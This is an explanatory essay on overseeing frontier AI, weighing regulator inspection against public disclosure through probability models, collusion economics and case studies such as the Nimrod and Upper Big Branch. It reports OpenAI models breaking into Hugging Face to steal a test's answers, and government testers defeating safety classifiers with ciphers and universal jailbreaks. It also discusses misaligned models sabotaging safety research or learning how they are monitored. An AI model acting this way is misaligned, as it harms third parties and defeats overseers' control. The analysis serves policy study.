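# Inspection by a regulator or disclosure to the public: error and corruption in the oversight of frontier AI

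## What is the choice between inspection and disclosure, and who sees what today?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon, and largely decide for themselves whether the results permit a release. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complained in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* that the companies both do the homework and grade it.

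A government that wants outsiders to assess an AI company has two basic options. It can appoint an inspector to examine the company's private evidence and reach a verdict, or it can make the company publish the evidence so that anyone competent can test the conclusions drawn from it.

In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo argued against relying on the inspector. Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, wants companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models. When the host, Luisa Rodriguez, asked what he would accept if that proved politically impossible, he suggested an auditor, or better, several independent ones, who could question a company and check its answers against low-level records. He called this "a lot better than nothing",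 but he wanted more because everyone else would have to trust those auditors on two counts.

Auditors would have to stay honest while companies and perhaps the government tried to corrupt them. They would also have to be good at the job, which Kokotajlo said is harder because they work with limited information and cannot discuss what they see with anyone outside. A scientist with a strange result normally shows it to colleagues, but an auditor under a confidentiality agreement has to decide largely alone whether the result is strange at all. If the evidence were public, academics, non-profit staff and rival companies could all scrutinize it, and the regulator could learn from their arguments.

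The two trusts correspond to two kinds of failure, corruption and honest error. Corruption is the use of an inspector's power for private or political gain. Honest error is a wrong verdict that an inspector reaches in good faith, through missing information, poor method or misjudgement. Either can produce a false clearance, a verdict that something is safe enough when it is not. A corrupt official can also use an inspection to punish a company that has done nothing wrong.

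The difficulty remains if the inspector is a public servant. Kokotajlo said that if a company were fully open to a government and to nobody else, somebody would still have to watch the government. His example was a president who secretly orders that AI systems be loyal to him in a constitutional crisis. An inspector who answers to that president is badly placed to report the order.

This is an argument from incentives and positions. Kokotajlo did not offer a case of a corrupted AI auditor or claim that publication would be sufficient. The argument also assumes that competent outsiders will read the published material and that it will be detailed enough for them to find mistakes. The Transformer article gives an example of the hoped-for effect. OpenAI's tests failed to catch an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, and outside experts might have spotted the mistake, though this is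 a guess about what readers would have done. A company can also publish something false. An inspector with access to the underlying logs can check the company's account against them, but a member of the public usually cannot.

### A scale of who sees how much, and how soon

Four arrangements recur in the debate.

- **Regulator inspection** is examination of a company by a public authority that sees non-public information and decides what follows.
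- **Third-party audit** is examination by a private body that is neither the company nor the state.
- **Confidential reporting** is information that a company must give to an authority and that the public does not see.
- **Public disclosure** is publication of safety information so that anyone may read, test and dispute it.

Confidential reporting differs from inspection in a way that matters a good deal for honest error, though people often confuse the two because both happen in private. An inspector chooses where to look, while an official who receives a report sees what the company thought worth writing down. If the company has overlooked a danger, the report will probably omit it too.

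All four can be compared by the number of readers, the depth of what they see and the delay before they see it, each of which can vary separately. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of great depth and very few readers. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anyone can read a safety summary on a company's website, but it has little depth.

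Delaying disclosure can undo its benefit. According to Transformer, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published any safety results, and until then outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities. But a company that would refuse to publish immediately may agree to publish after a short delay. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies tell auditors and regulators early how an internal model relates to the public ones, and tell everyone else a little later.

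A government can choose between inspection and disclosure separately for each kind of evidence, which is how the existing rules work.

### Who receives what under four regimes

The table's entries for California and New York follow the statutes, using AGORA's archived copy of the Californian act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

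| Regime | What anyone may read | What an authority receives in confidence | Does one body alone see the decisive evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Each large company's safety framework; a transparency report with each new model, including summaries of its risk assessments | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of risk from internal use, by default every three months | The company alone holds the full evidence. One state office receives the confidential reports and may pass incident reports on |
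| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same, plus a list of the large companies that have registered | Incident reports within 72 hours; summaries of risk from internal use | As in California, with an office in the Department of Financial Services as the recipient |
| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | A summary of training content; summaries of safety frameworks and model reports where these help to address serious risks | Full model reports and reports of serious incidents | Largely yes: the AI Office, part of the European Commission |
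| United Kingdom, AI Security Institute | What the Institute publishes about its tests | Whatever access a company agrees to give | For its own tests, the Institute and the company; other testers may have separate access |

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The US federal government reviews some models before release under a framework it has not published.

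**California.** The state's approach grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that the governor requested in 2024. It recommended a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies would publish information about their systems, and third-party evaluators and whistleblowers would help check whether it was true. The legislature adopted the recommendations on publication more fully than those on verification.

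SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk, which is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds, set by the company itself, for when it considers a model dangerous. When the company releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

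The Office of Emergency Services receives confidential reports, but the Act gives it no power to test a model or to demand the full assessment behind a summary. An earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits from 2030 to check whether companies followed their own safety protocols, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted text contains no such requirement.

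A powerful model that a company uses only internally triggers no public report under SB 53. The duty to publish a transparency report begins when a company deploys a model, and the law defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, a late amendment replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries to the Office. These assessments may matter most, because companies increasingly use their strongest models to do AI research. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model in that position could tamper with safety research or poison the training data of its successors. They add that neither SB 53 nor the European Code specifies what a company should reveal about such use.

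The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. That is a fair rule for deciding whom to fine. But it means the penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies to lying and carelessness and does little about reasonable mistakes, which somebody still has to notice.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's published framework with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. As Fortune (2026) reported, the framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that the model had crossed that threshold and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI disputed the allegation. The Midas Project could make the allegation only because the framework was public, and it didn't need a regulator's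 permission.

**New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Some differences remain. In New York, a company has 72 hours to report an incident once it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. A company in California may set its own reasonable schedule for the summaries on internal use, but in New York the office must agree to the schedule. The New York office may also consider adding reporting or publication requirements by regulation, so it could perhaps make some evidence public without a new statute. The companies pay the office's running costs.

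**The European Union** comes closest to inspection by a regulator. A company that signs the Code of Practice, a voluntary route to showing compliance with the AI Act, sends the AI Office a report on each of its most capable models. The report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop other models, according to the Code's text as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. European officials can therefore check a company's account in a way that Californian officials cannot. But the Commission both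 receives the evidence and judges it, and outsiders see summaries at most, so the public has to trust a single institution in both of the ways Kokotajlo describes.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models by agreement with the companies. Its work provides some of the better evidence for private access. Anthropic and OpenAI let the Institute and its American counterpart examine non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen out dangerous requests. According to Charnock and colleagues, the government testers found several ways round them, including requests in cipher and "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies then used the findings to strengthen the filters. Publishing the same material at the outset would have given it to attackers too. However, a company may refuse access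 or offer less next time.

### An incident that the confidential channel missed

California's reporting system had its first large test in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. They had, in effect, tried to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

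California's Office of Emergency Services was not entitled to a report on the hack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published in the San Francisco outlet Mission Local, attributes this to the law's narrow scope. It quotes Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office, who told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

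SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The second and third are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, but these count only if someone is injured or dies. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI concluded that only the fourth could apply to the Hugging Face break-in, and they doubted that it clearly did.

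The public learned of the affair from the victim, then from OpenAI, and then from outside investigators, none of whom were acting under SB 53. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that by late August OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed. The incident shows how much depends on a definition that legislators wrote before the event. A lower threshold would fix this particular gap, and one incident does not show that confidential reporting fails in general.

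If the break-in had qualified, the public would not have learned much more from the state. Suppose a company discovers a qualifying incident in February 2027. It must tell the Office within 15 days, or a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The report to the Office is exempt from public-records requests. The incident would next appear in an annual account for the legislature and the governor, due about January 2028. The Office may include only anonymised and aggregated information in that account. As Johnson (2025), a reporter at the news site CalMatters, pointed out before the law took effect, readers of the account will not learn which models were involved. A researcher who wanted to examine the model, or a customer who was using it, could not identify it from the account.

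### Why companies and governments want confidentiality

The most familiar reason against public disclosure is protecting trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that a company that discloses how much computing power it uses for internal models may reveal its research strategy or alert competitors to a new training run months before release. They also raise a less selfish worry, that if one company announced it had shifted much of its computing power to automated AI research, its rivals might feel compelled to do the same. Disclosure intended to make the AI race safer would then have sped it up.

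The security argument for secrecy is harder to dispute. A detailed account of a safeguard can help someone defeat it, and a misaligned model might learn from published documents how its developer monitors it. When California's legislators exempted incident reports, internal-risk assessments and whistleblower reports from the public's right of access, they found that disclosure might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

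The argument from candour is that people write more frankly for a small audience. A company that expects headlines has a reason to describe an embarrassing failure vaguely, or to avoid investigating it closely. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company invites scrutiny from the public and from regulators if it admits to letting its models work for long periods with little human oversight. They think that publishing high-level summaries and giving the details privately to regulators and trusted third parties would deal with most of the risks of disclosure, though they concede that this cannot remove the risk to a company's reputation. It is not obvious that this risk should be removed, because if a practice looks alarming once people know about it, that may be a good reason for them to know.

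Some of these reasons are stronger than others, but the rules tend to treat them alike. Under SB 53 a company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the company itself first decides what qualifies. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The Act does not assign any official to routinely compare the two versions, so a reader who suspects that a company has redacted an embarrassing test result as a "trade secret" has no direct way to check.

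Splitting the evidence as Charnock and colleagues propose is probably the most workable answer to the security problem, but it means that the fewest outsiders can check the judgements where a false clearance would do the most harm. This is because the case for showing the details to very few people is stronger when a capability is more dangerous or the safeguard around it is more fragile.

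## How much protection does one inspector give, and what do more checks add?

A rough calculation shows what it costs to let very few people check a judgement. Suppose that a new AI model has a dangerous flaw and that one inspector decides whether the company may release it. Let c be the probability that the inspector is corrupt, and assume that a corrupt inspector always clears the model. Let m be the probability that an honest inspector misses the flaw. The inspector is honest with probability 1 − c, so the probability F of a false clearance is

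F = c + (1 − c)m.

With c = 0.05 and m = 0.20, F = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24. The flawed model gets through about one time in four.

These inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured c or m for frontier AI, so the comparisons are more useful than the totals. Honest error accounts for 19 of the 24 percentage points. Eliminating corruption would only reduce F to 20%, while halving inspectors' honest misses would reduce it to 14.5%. Reducing corruption matters more if inspectors are skilled but easily bought. With c = 0.30 and m = 0.05, F is about 34%, nearly all of it from corruption.

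### A second inspector

Suppose that a second inspector, equally able and equally corruptible, examines the same model, and that the two fail independently. If the company needs both clearances, the probability that a flawed model gets through falls from 24% to 0.24², or 5.8%. If either clearance is enough, the flawed model gets through whenever at least one inspector fails, and the probability rises to 1 − 0.76², or 42%.

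Administrators often regard this kind of duplication as waste. The political scientist Martin Landau defended it in a 1969 essay, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, which opens with a flight he took as a passenger. The plane's rudder was impaired, but the pilot compensated with other features of the plane and landed. Landau argued that airliners are reliable because they are so redundant. In a passage that Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes, he warned that nobody in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could detect an error. A single inspector is in much the same position, with no second result to compare with the first.

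The pilot was lucky that the other controls did not depend on the rudder. Two inspectors may be much less independent than those controls. They may read the same company report, run the same tests or have had the same teachers. When several checks fail at once because they share a weakness, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor approximation from reliability engineering. It divides each inspector's probability of failure into a shared part, β, which defeats every inspector together, and an individual part, 1 − β. For two inspectors,

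F₂ = βF + ((1 − β)F)².

If β is 0.30, F₂ = 0.072 + 0.028, or about 10%. The second inspector still more than halves the risk, but most of what remains is the shared term, which more inspectors do not reduce. Even ten inspectors would let the flawed model through 7.2% of the time. A very small shared part matters when there are many backups. Ten machine components that each fail 1% of the time would all fail together once in 10^20 trials if they were independent. If 1% of their failures had a common cause, they would all fail together about once in 10,000 trials.

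The approximation is crude, since it assumes that a shared weakness defeats everybody. Nuclear engineers mostly use models with more parameters, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They can estimate those parameters from records of component failures. No comparable record exists for inspectors of AI, so the 30% is a guess.

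Two inspectors may answer to the same official, who can order both to clear a model. If that official has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the probability of false clearance is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20², or 8.8%, and adding more inspectors under the official cannot reduce it below 5%. Inspectors can also fail together without any contact, because some flaws are harder to see. Suppose that honest inspectors miss 5% of easy flaws and 35% of hard ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. They still miss 20% on average, but two inspectors working separately will let through 7.8% of flawed models, instead of the 5.8% expected if all flaws were equally hard to see.

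### Three reviewers and the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He discussed the case again, by then as a judge, in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He explained that since the 1960s the aircraft's design and later modifications had created a risk of fuel touching pipes at 400 degrees. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm.

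The aircraft's safety case should have revealed the danger. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and British regulations had required one for military aircraft since September 2002. On paper, the Nimrod's safety case received plenty of scrutiny. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team the third, according to an extract from the inquiry's findings in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. If each had independently had a 24% chance of missing the danger, all three would have missed it about 1.4% of the time.

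In practice they relied on one another. The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser, but it signed off the work, according to Haddon-Cave during a PowerPoint session. At that point 40% of the identified risks were still open or not properly mitigated, including the one that later destroyed the aircraft.

The reviewers also shared the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The inquiry found that this assumption was widespread, in a passage quoted by Bruxelles2 (2009), a defence news site. Anyone who believed it had little reason to treat the safety case as more than paperwork. Honest error does not explain everything, however, because the inquiry also found, by Bruxelles2's account, that BAE had deliberately failed to warn its customer of the extent of the danger. BAE Systems'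 *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepted responsibility for failings in how the company had applied its own procedures, and apologised for them.

The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, were best placed to disagree with the safety case, but they had no part in drawing it up and very few of them knew it existed. More auditors might not have helped, because audits of military safety cases tended to look at the process and ignore the substance. Haddon-Cave noted that a former inspector of railways had made the same complaint to the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

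The accident shows how several names on a document can amount to roughly one check, though a single case investigated with hindsight can't establish the usual value of β or prove that the Kinloss engineers would have spotted the danger. Haddon-Cave recommended a single concise "risk case" for each aircraft rather than more names. The regulator would own it, and front-line staff would help to write it. In his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations and its plan for a new independent airworthiness authority.

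Formal separation is also an imperfect guide to independence in practice. In *Normalisation of Deviance*, Pennington noted that the inquiry sat on Ministry of Defence premises with some staff on loan from the ministry, but thought the inquiry's conclusions left no doubt about its independence.

### Two hundred readers

Publication brings in readers whom neither the company nor the regulator has chosen. Most will be much less likely than an inspector to find any particular flaw. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the published part contains the decisive evidence, and that each of 200 readers has a 1% chance of spotting the flaw if it does. If the evidence is published, the probability that at least one reader notices the flaw is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. Overall, the readers catch the flaw 43% of the time and miss it 57%. The probability that the inspector and all the readers miss it is 0.24 ×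 0.57, or about 14%.

| Who checks | Flawed models that get through |
|---|---|
| One inspector | 24% |
| Two inspectors, independent | 5.8% |
| Two inspectors, 30% of failures shared | 10% |
| One inspector and 200 readers, 50% chance that the decisive evidence is public | 14% |
| The same, with 2,000 readers | 12% |
| The same, with 200 readers who each have a 0.1% chance of spotting the flaw | 22% |
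| One inspector and 200 readers, 90% chance that the evidence is public | 5.3% |
| One inspector and 200 readers, 10% chance that the evidence is public | 22% |
| Two inspectors, 30% of failures shared, and 200 readers | 5.7% |

With these inputs, a second inspector adds more protection than 200 readers do, even after allowing for shared failures. The readers do better only when the chance that the decisive evidence is public exceeds about two thirds. Recruiting more readers soon stops helping, because nobody can spot a flaw in a document the company has withheld. If companies split the evidence as Charnock and colleagues propose, the row with a 10% chance is probably more realistic for the most dangerous abilities.

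The 14% figure also assumes that the inspector's failures are unrelated to what the company publishes. A company that has bribed its inspector would probably also leave the decisive evidence out of its public report. If it always did, readers could correct only the inspector's honest errors, and about 16% of flawed models would get through. Readers can also share a blind spot, especially if they all rely on the company's description of how it ran a test.

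### False alarms and ignored warnings

Each additional reader can also raise a false alarm. If each of the 200 readers has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, 87% of safe models will attract at least one false alarm. If 10 models in every 100 have a real flaw, the readers will correctly identify about four of them and raise false alarms about 78 of the 90 safe ones. Somebody with time and expertise has to sort through the warnings, and may stop reading them carefully after dozens of false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per reader would reduce the number of safe models wrongly flagged to about 16.

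Inspectors have the same problem in a milder form. If two inspectors each wrongly object to a safe model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, a company that needs clearance from both faces a wrongful objection 19% of the time. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a flawed model could do and how much is lost when a safe one is delayed.

Spotting a flaw also helps only if someone with the power to act believes the finding in time. If half of the readers' correct findings lead to no action, the proportion of flawed models that get through rises from 14% to 19%. A reader who first sees the evidence after release can at best limit the damage.

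### When checkers rely on each other

This section has so far assumed that an inspector works just as hard with a colleague as without one. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier work on redundancy had likewise taken agencies' behaviour as given. In Ting's model, agencies choose how much effort to make, and their goals may differ from those of the politician who oversees them. An inspector who knows that a colleague will look at the same evidence can leave the tedious parts to that colleague, who may do the same.

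The best-known warning about adding checks concerns guards at nuclear facilities. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards on American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards might reduce security in three ways. The first is common-mode error, in which the added guards introduce or share a weakness that can defeat the whole force, for instance if one of them is secretly working for thieves. The second is social shirking, which is the free riding that Ting's model allows for. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel well protected take more risks. An AI company might do this by testing its own models less carefully because several agencies would test them later.

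Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and found support for two of the three ideas, including common-mode error. A simulation built on Sagan's hypotheses can show that they are consistent with one another, but not how often real organisations behave that way. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, suggested other ways a larger force might do harm, such as weakening the guards' sense that they were valued members of a team. Interviews and other reports gave some evidence of this at American plants. Even so, Bunn thought these arguments showed only that the size of a guard force needs careful planning, and left open the possibility that more guards would bring a substantial benefit.

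The calculations support Bunn, at least for a second inspector. If 30% of failures are shared, two inspectors remain better than one until the share of flaws each honest inspector misses rises from 20% to about 43%. Overcompensation would cancel the benefit only if companies submitted about 2.4 times as many flawed models. Shirking on that scale is possible, and the Nimrod's reviewers may have come close to it, but a modest loss of effort would not make the second inspector useless. The case for a fifth or sixth is much weaker, because each new inspector adds less protection while the temptation to rely on the others probably grows.

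### The price of an inspector's silence

The probability of corruption, c, can also rise when a company has more to lose, because the company will offer more and an inspector who would refuse a small favour might accept a large one. Economists have studied this as collusion between a supervisor and the party being supervised.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), a working paper for an article published in 1986, is the starting point. In its main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample. Their employer sees only that the parts arrive. If the employer can also see every payment between the two, it can easily solve the problem by giving the engineer a fixed salary, so that the engineer gains nothing by lying, and paying the worker less when the engineer reports more faults.

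Hidden payments undo this arrangement. Each fault that the engineer leaves out of the report raises the worker's pay, and the two can share the gain. The engineer therefore under-reports, and the employer learns nothing and gains nothing from hiring an engineer. Tirole made clear that this is an extreme case. If the employer can later observe some result that reflects the parts' true quality, it can tie the engineer's pay to that result and restore some of the incentive to report honestly. A harmful incident after release would provide some evidence about an AI inspector's work, but only once the harm had occurred.

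Tirole expected most hidden payments to take forms other than money, and thought long relationships made them easier to arrange. He suggested that this helps explain why some governments have independent civil servants who move from post to post. However, a newly assigned inspector knows less about the company, a drawback that his argument about collusion does not cover. If rotation halved c to 2.5% but raised honest misses from 20% to 25%, false clearances would rise from 24% to about 27%.

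A heavier penalty may deter the company, but it also makes the inspector's silence more valuable. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) showed that raising a company manager's punishment raises the bribe the manager may offer an auditor, and so the cost of preventing collusion. Suppose that an adverse report would cost an AI company $100 million. The company would pay almost that much to avoid it, so a government that relied on rewards would have to offer the inspector about $100 million for an honest adverse report, and twice that if it doubled the penalty.

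Sending a second auditor at random is a cheaper way to deter collusion. The optimal contract in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* may combine an internal auditor, who costs nothing but can collude, with occasional visits from an expensive external auditor who can't. To continue the example with invented sums, suppose that an external auditor re-examines a quarter of all cases and always finds the truth, and that a company caught bribing loses $400 million in total. Even before the company pays the inspector anything, its expected loss from bribery is $100 million, as much as an honest adverse report would cost it, so a bribe isn't worth offering. If the external auditor re-examined only a tenth of cases, the company would still be willing to pay up to $60 million.

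The result assumes an external auditor who cannot be bought, an assumption Kokotajlo doubts. Researchers have since tried random re-checks, along with other reforms, on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. For frontier AI, the re-checker would also need enough access and skill to catch a false report, and few people outside the companies have both.

Preventing every bribe may not be worthwhile. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996), the employer does not know whether an auditor is honest. To deter collusion, it must reward every auditor for refusing a bribe, including those who would have refused anyway. If it tolerates collusion, dishonest auditors make audits a weaker deterrent. When dishonest auditors are rare, most of the reward money goes to people who did not need it. This reasoning suits an employer worried about ordinary losses better than a government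 worried about a catastrophe, where a single false clearance could do far more damage than the rewards would cost.

An inspector can also be paid not to look, and can then truthfully report having seen no danger. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguished this from paying a supervisor to misreport a finding. They found that the employer can ignore deals not to look if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Thorough testing of a frontier model is expensive and may find nothing, so a regulator may not be able to ignore such deals.

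Dividing the work between agencies may make corrupt deals with companies harder. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) argues that splitting tasks and sources of information among self-interested regulators reduces what any one of them can offer a company. For example, one agency might examine what a model can do while another examines the safeguards around it, so that neither could sell a full clearance. In the paper, the benefit holds when the regulators make "safe" collusive offers, meaning ones that the company would accept whatever its private circumstances. Splitting the work could also increase honest error if the danger lies in the combination of a model's ability and a weak safeguard, because neither agency would see both. A government worried mainly about competence might therefore prefer to have each agency carry out a complete review.

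These models are arguments about incentives and contain no data on AI regulators. They are most useful for showing which remedies depend on someone being incorruptible. Public scrutiny depends on this less than the other remedies do, because a company would find it hard to bribe a crowd of strangers. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, modelled a regulator who may come to identify with the industry, and a hearing at which advocacy groups can try to change a proposed decision about prices. The value of that arrangement depended partly on how effective the groups were as watchdogs. For AI, how effective such groups were would depend on how much of the evidence they could read before the hearing and whether the regulator had to respond to what they found.

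## How do honest inspectors miss dangers?

Honest error may let through more dangerous products than corruption does. Past disasters cannot show how often either occurs, because investigators write up the inspections that failed and seldom the ones that worked. But their reports explain in detail how officials overlooked a danger and who eventually noticed it. A different part of the inspection failed in each of five well-documented American cases.

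### Upper Big Branch: a faulty screening program

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The federal regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), already knew the mine had problems. Its inspectors had proposed more than $1 million in fines there in the previous year (Insurance Journal, 2010).

The agency lacked a reliable way to turn many separate citations into tougher action. A 1977 law allows it to crack down on a mine with a "pattern of violations", and in 2007 it began using a computer program to find such mines. The program searched two years of citations and listed the mines that met certain criteria. The operator of a listed mine normally received a warning letter, and could then avoid the crackdown by cutting the mine's rate of serious violations by 30%, or to the national average for similar mines. When MSHA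 ran the program on the two years to August 2009, it failed to count eight citations at Upper Big Branch, half of them about ventilation, and the mine did not appear on the list.

Agency staff found the mistake a week after the explosion, and government auditors then looked for others. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) describes three more logic errors. The auditors ran MSHA's program and a corrected version on the same copy of the agency's data. The corrected version listed 21 mines, while MSHA's listed 17, missing five coal mines and wrongly including one. The auditors blamed MSHA for building the program without the testing and documentation that are normal for important software. They could not tell which earlier lists were wrong, because the agency had kept no old copies of its data.

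Outsiders had little chance of catching the errors. The published criteria called for at least 20 serious citations at an underground mine, but the program looked for more than 20, so anyone who tried to reproduce the list would have used the wrong rule.

Joe Main, who ran MSHA, said the programming error had no impact on the disaster. He said the mine had already reduced its violations by nearly 65% without a letter, more than a letter would have required. Three members of Congress, including George Miller, chairman of the House labour committee, called the mistake "deeply disturbing" and demanded an investigation. At a hearing in February, lawmakers had cited MSHA data showing that mines cut serious violations by 72% after receiving a letter.

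The two percentages are close enough to suggest that a letter would have added little, although neither measures the effect of letters well. Mines receive letters after an unusually bad spell, so some of the later improvement would probably have happened anyway. Upper Big Branch had also met the criteria in 2007, reduced its serious violations and avoided the crackdown, but two years later it had enough citations to qualify again. Operators that failed to improve also had little to fear. From 2007 to 2009 MSHA sent letters to 68 operators, and its district managers recommended the full sanction for nine mines, but the agency did not enforce it against any of them.

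A deliberate rule may have mattered more than the bug. Since 1990 MSHA had counted only final citations, so an operator could keep citations out of the calculation for months or years by contesting them. Officials conceded that Upper Big Branch would have had a pattern of violations if they had counted the contested citations. The law did not require MSHA to exclude them. Managers also capped the number of mines each office could select, because monitoring them took so much staff time, and 10 coal mines received no letter solely because of the cap.

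Laboratory testing caused another delay. On 15 March 2010 an inspector collected dust samples at Upper Big Branch to check whether the operator had spread enough powdered limestone to stop coal dust from exploding. MSHA's laboratory first used the samples in a trial of a portable meter. It completed its own tests on 7 April, two days after the explosion, and the agency then cited the mine for a serious violation. The auditors had no evidence at the time that coal dust had contributed to the disaster, but they thought the delay showed how much prompt testing mattered.

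People also disagreed about whether better enforcement in general would have saved the miners. MSHA's internal review found that inspectors had missed accumulations of coal dust and flaws in the ventilation plan, but concluded that the agency's actions did not cause the explosion, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA review describes enforcement mistakes at UBB*. In its summary of the review, MSHA (2012) also admitted that a lack of resources had led it to skip six investigations into whether the mine's managers had knowingly broken the rules. But an independent panel concluded that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it (Claims Journal, 2012). Both the panel and Main could be right, because the panel was judging MSHA's enforcement as a whole and Main was talking about one missing letter.

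### The Boeing 737 MAX: facts that the regulator never had

MSHA had the citations but lost track of some of them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, approved the Boeing 737 MAX without some of the facts it needed.

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with a flight-control system called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 346 people in all. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Democratic staff wrote the report, as WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* noted,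 so its judgments of blame come from one party.

A key assumption was that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted push from MCAS. The House Transportation Committee's final report discusses a test in which a Boeing pilot took about 10 seconds to respond, and the result was rated catastrophic. An official who did not know about that test had much less reason to question the assumption.

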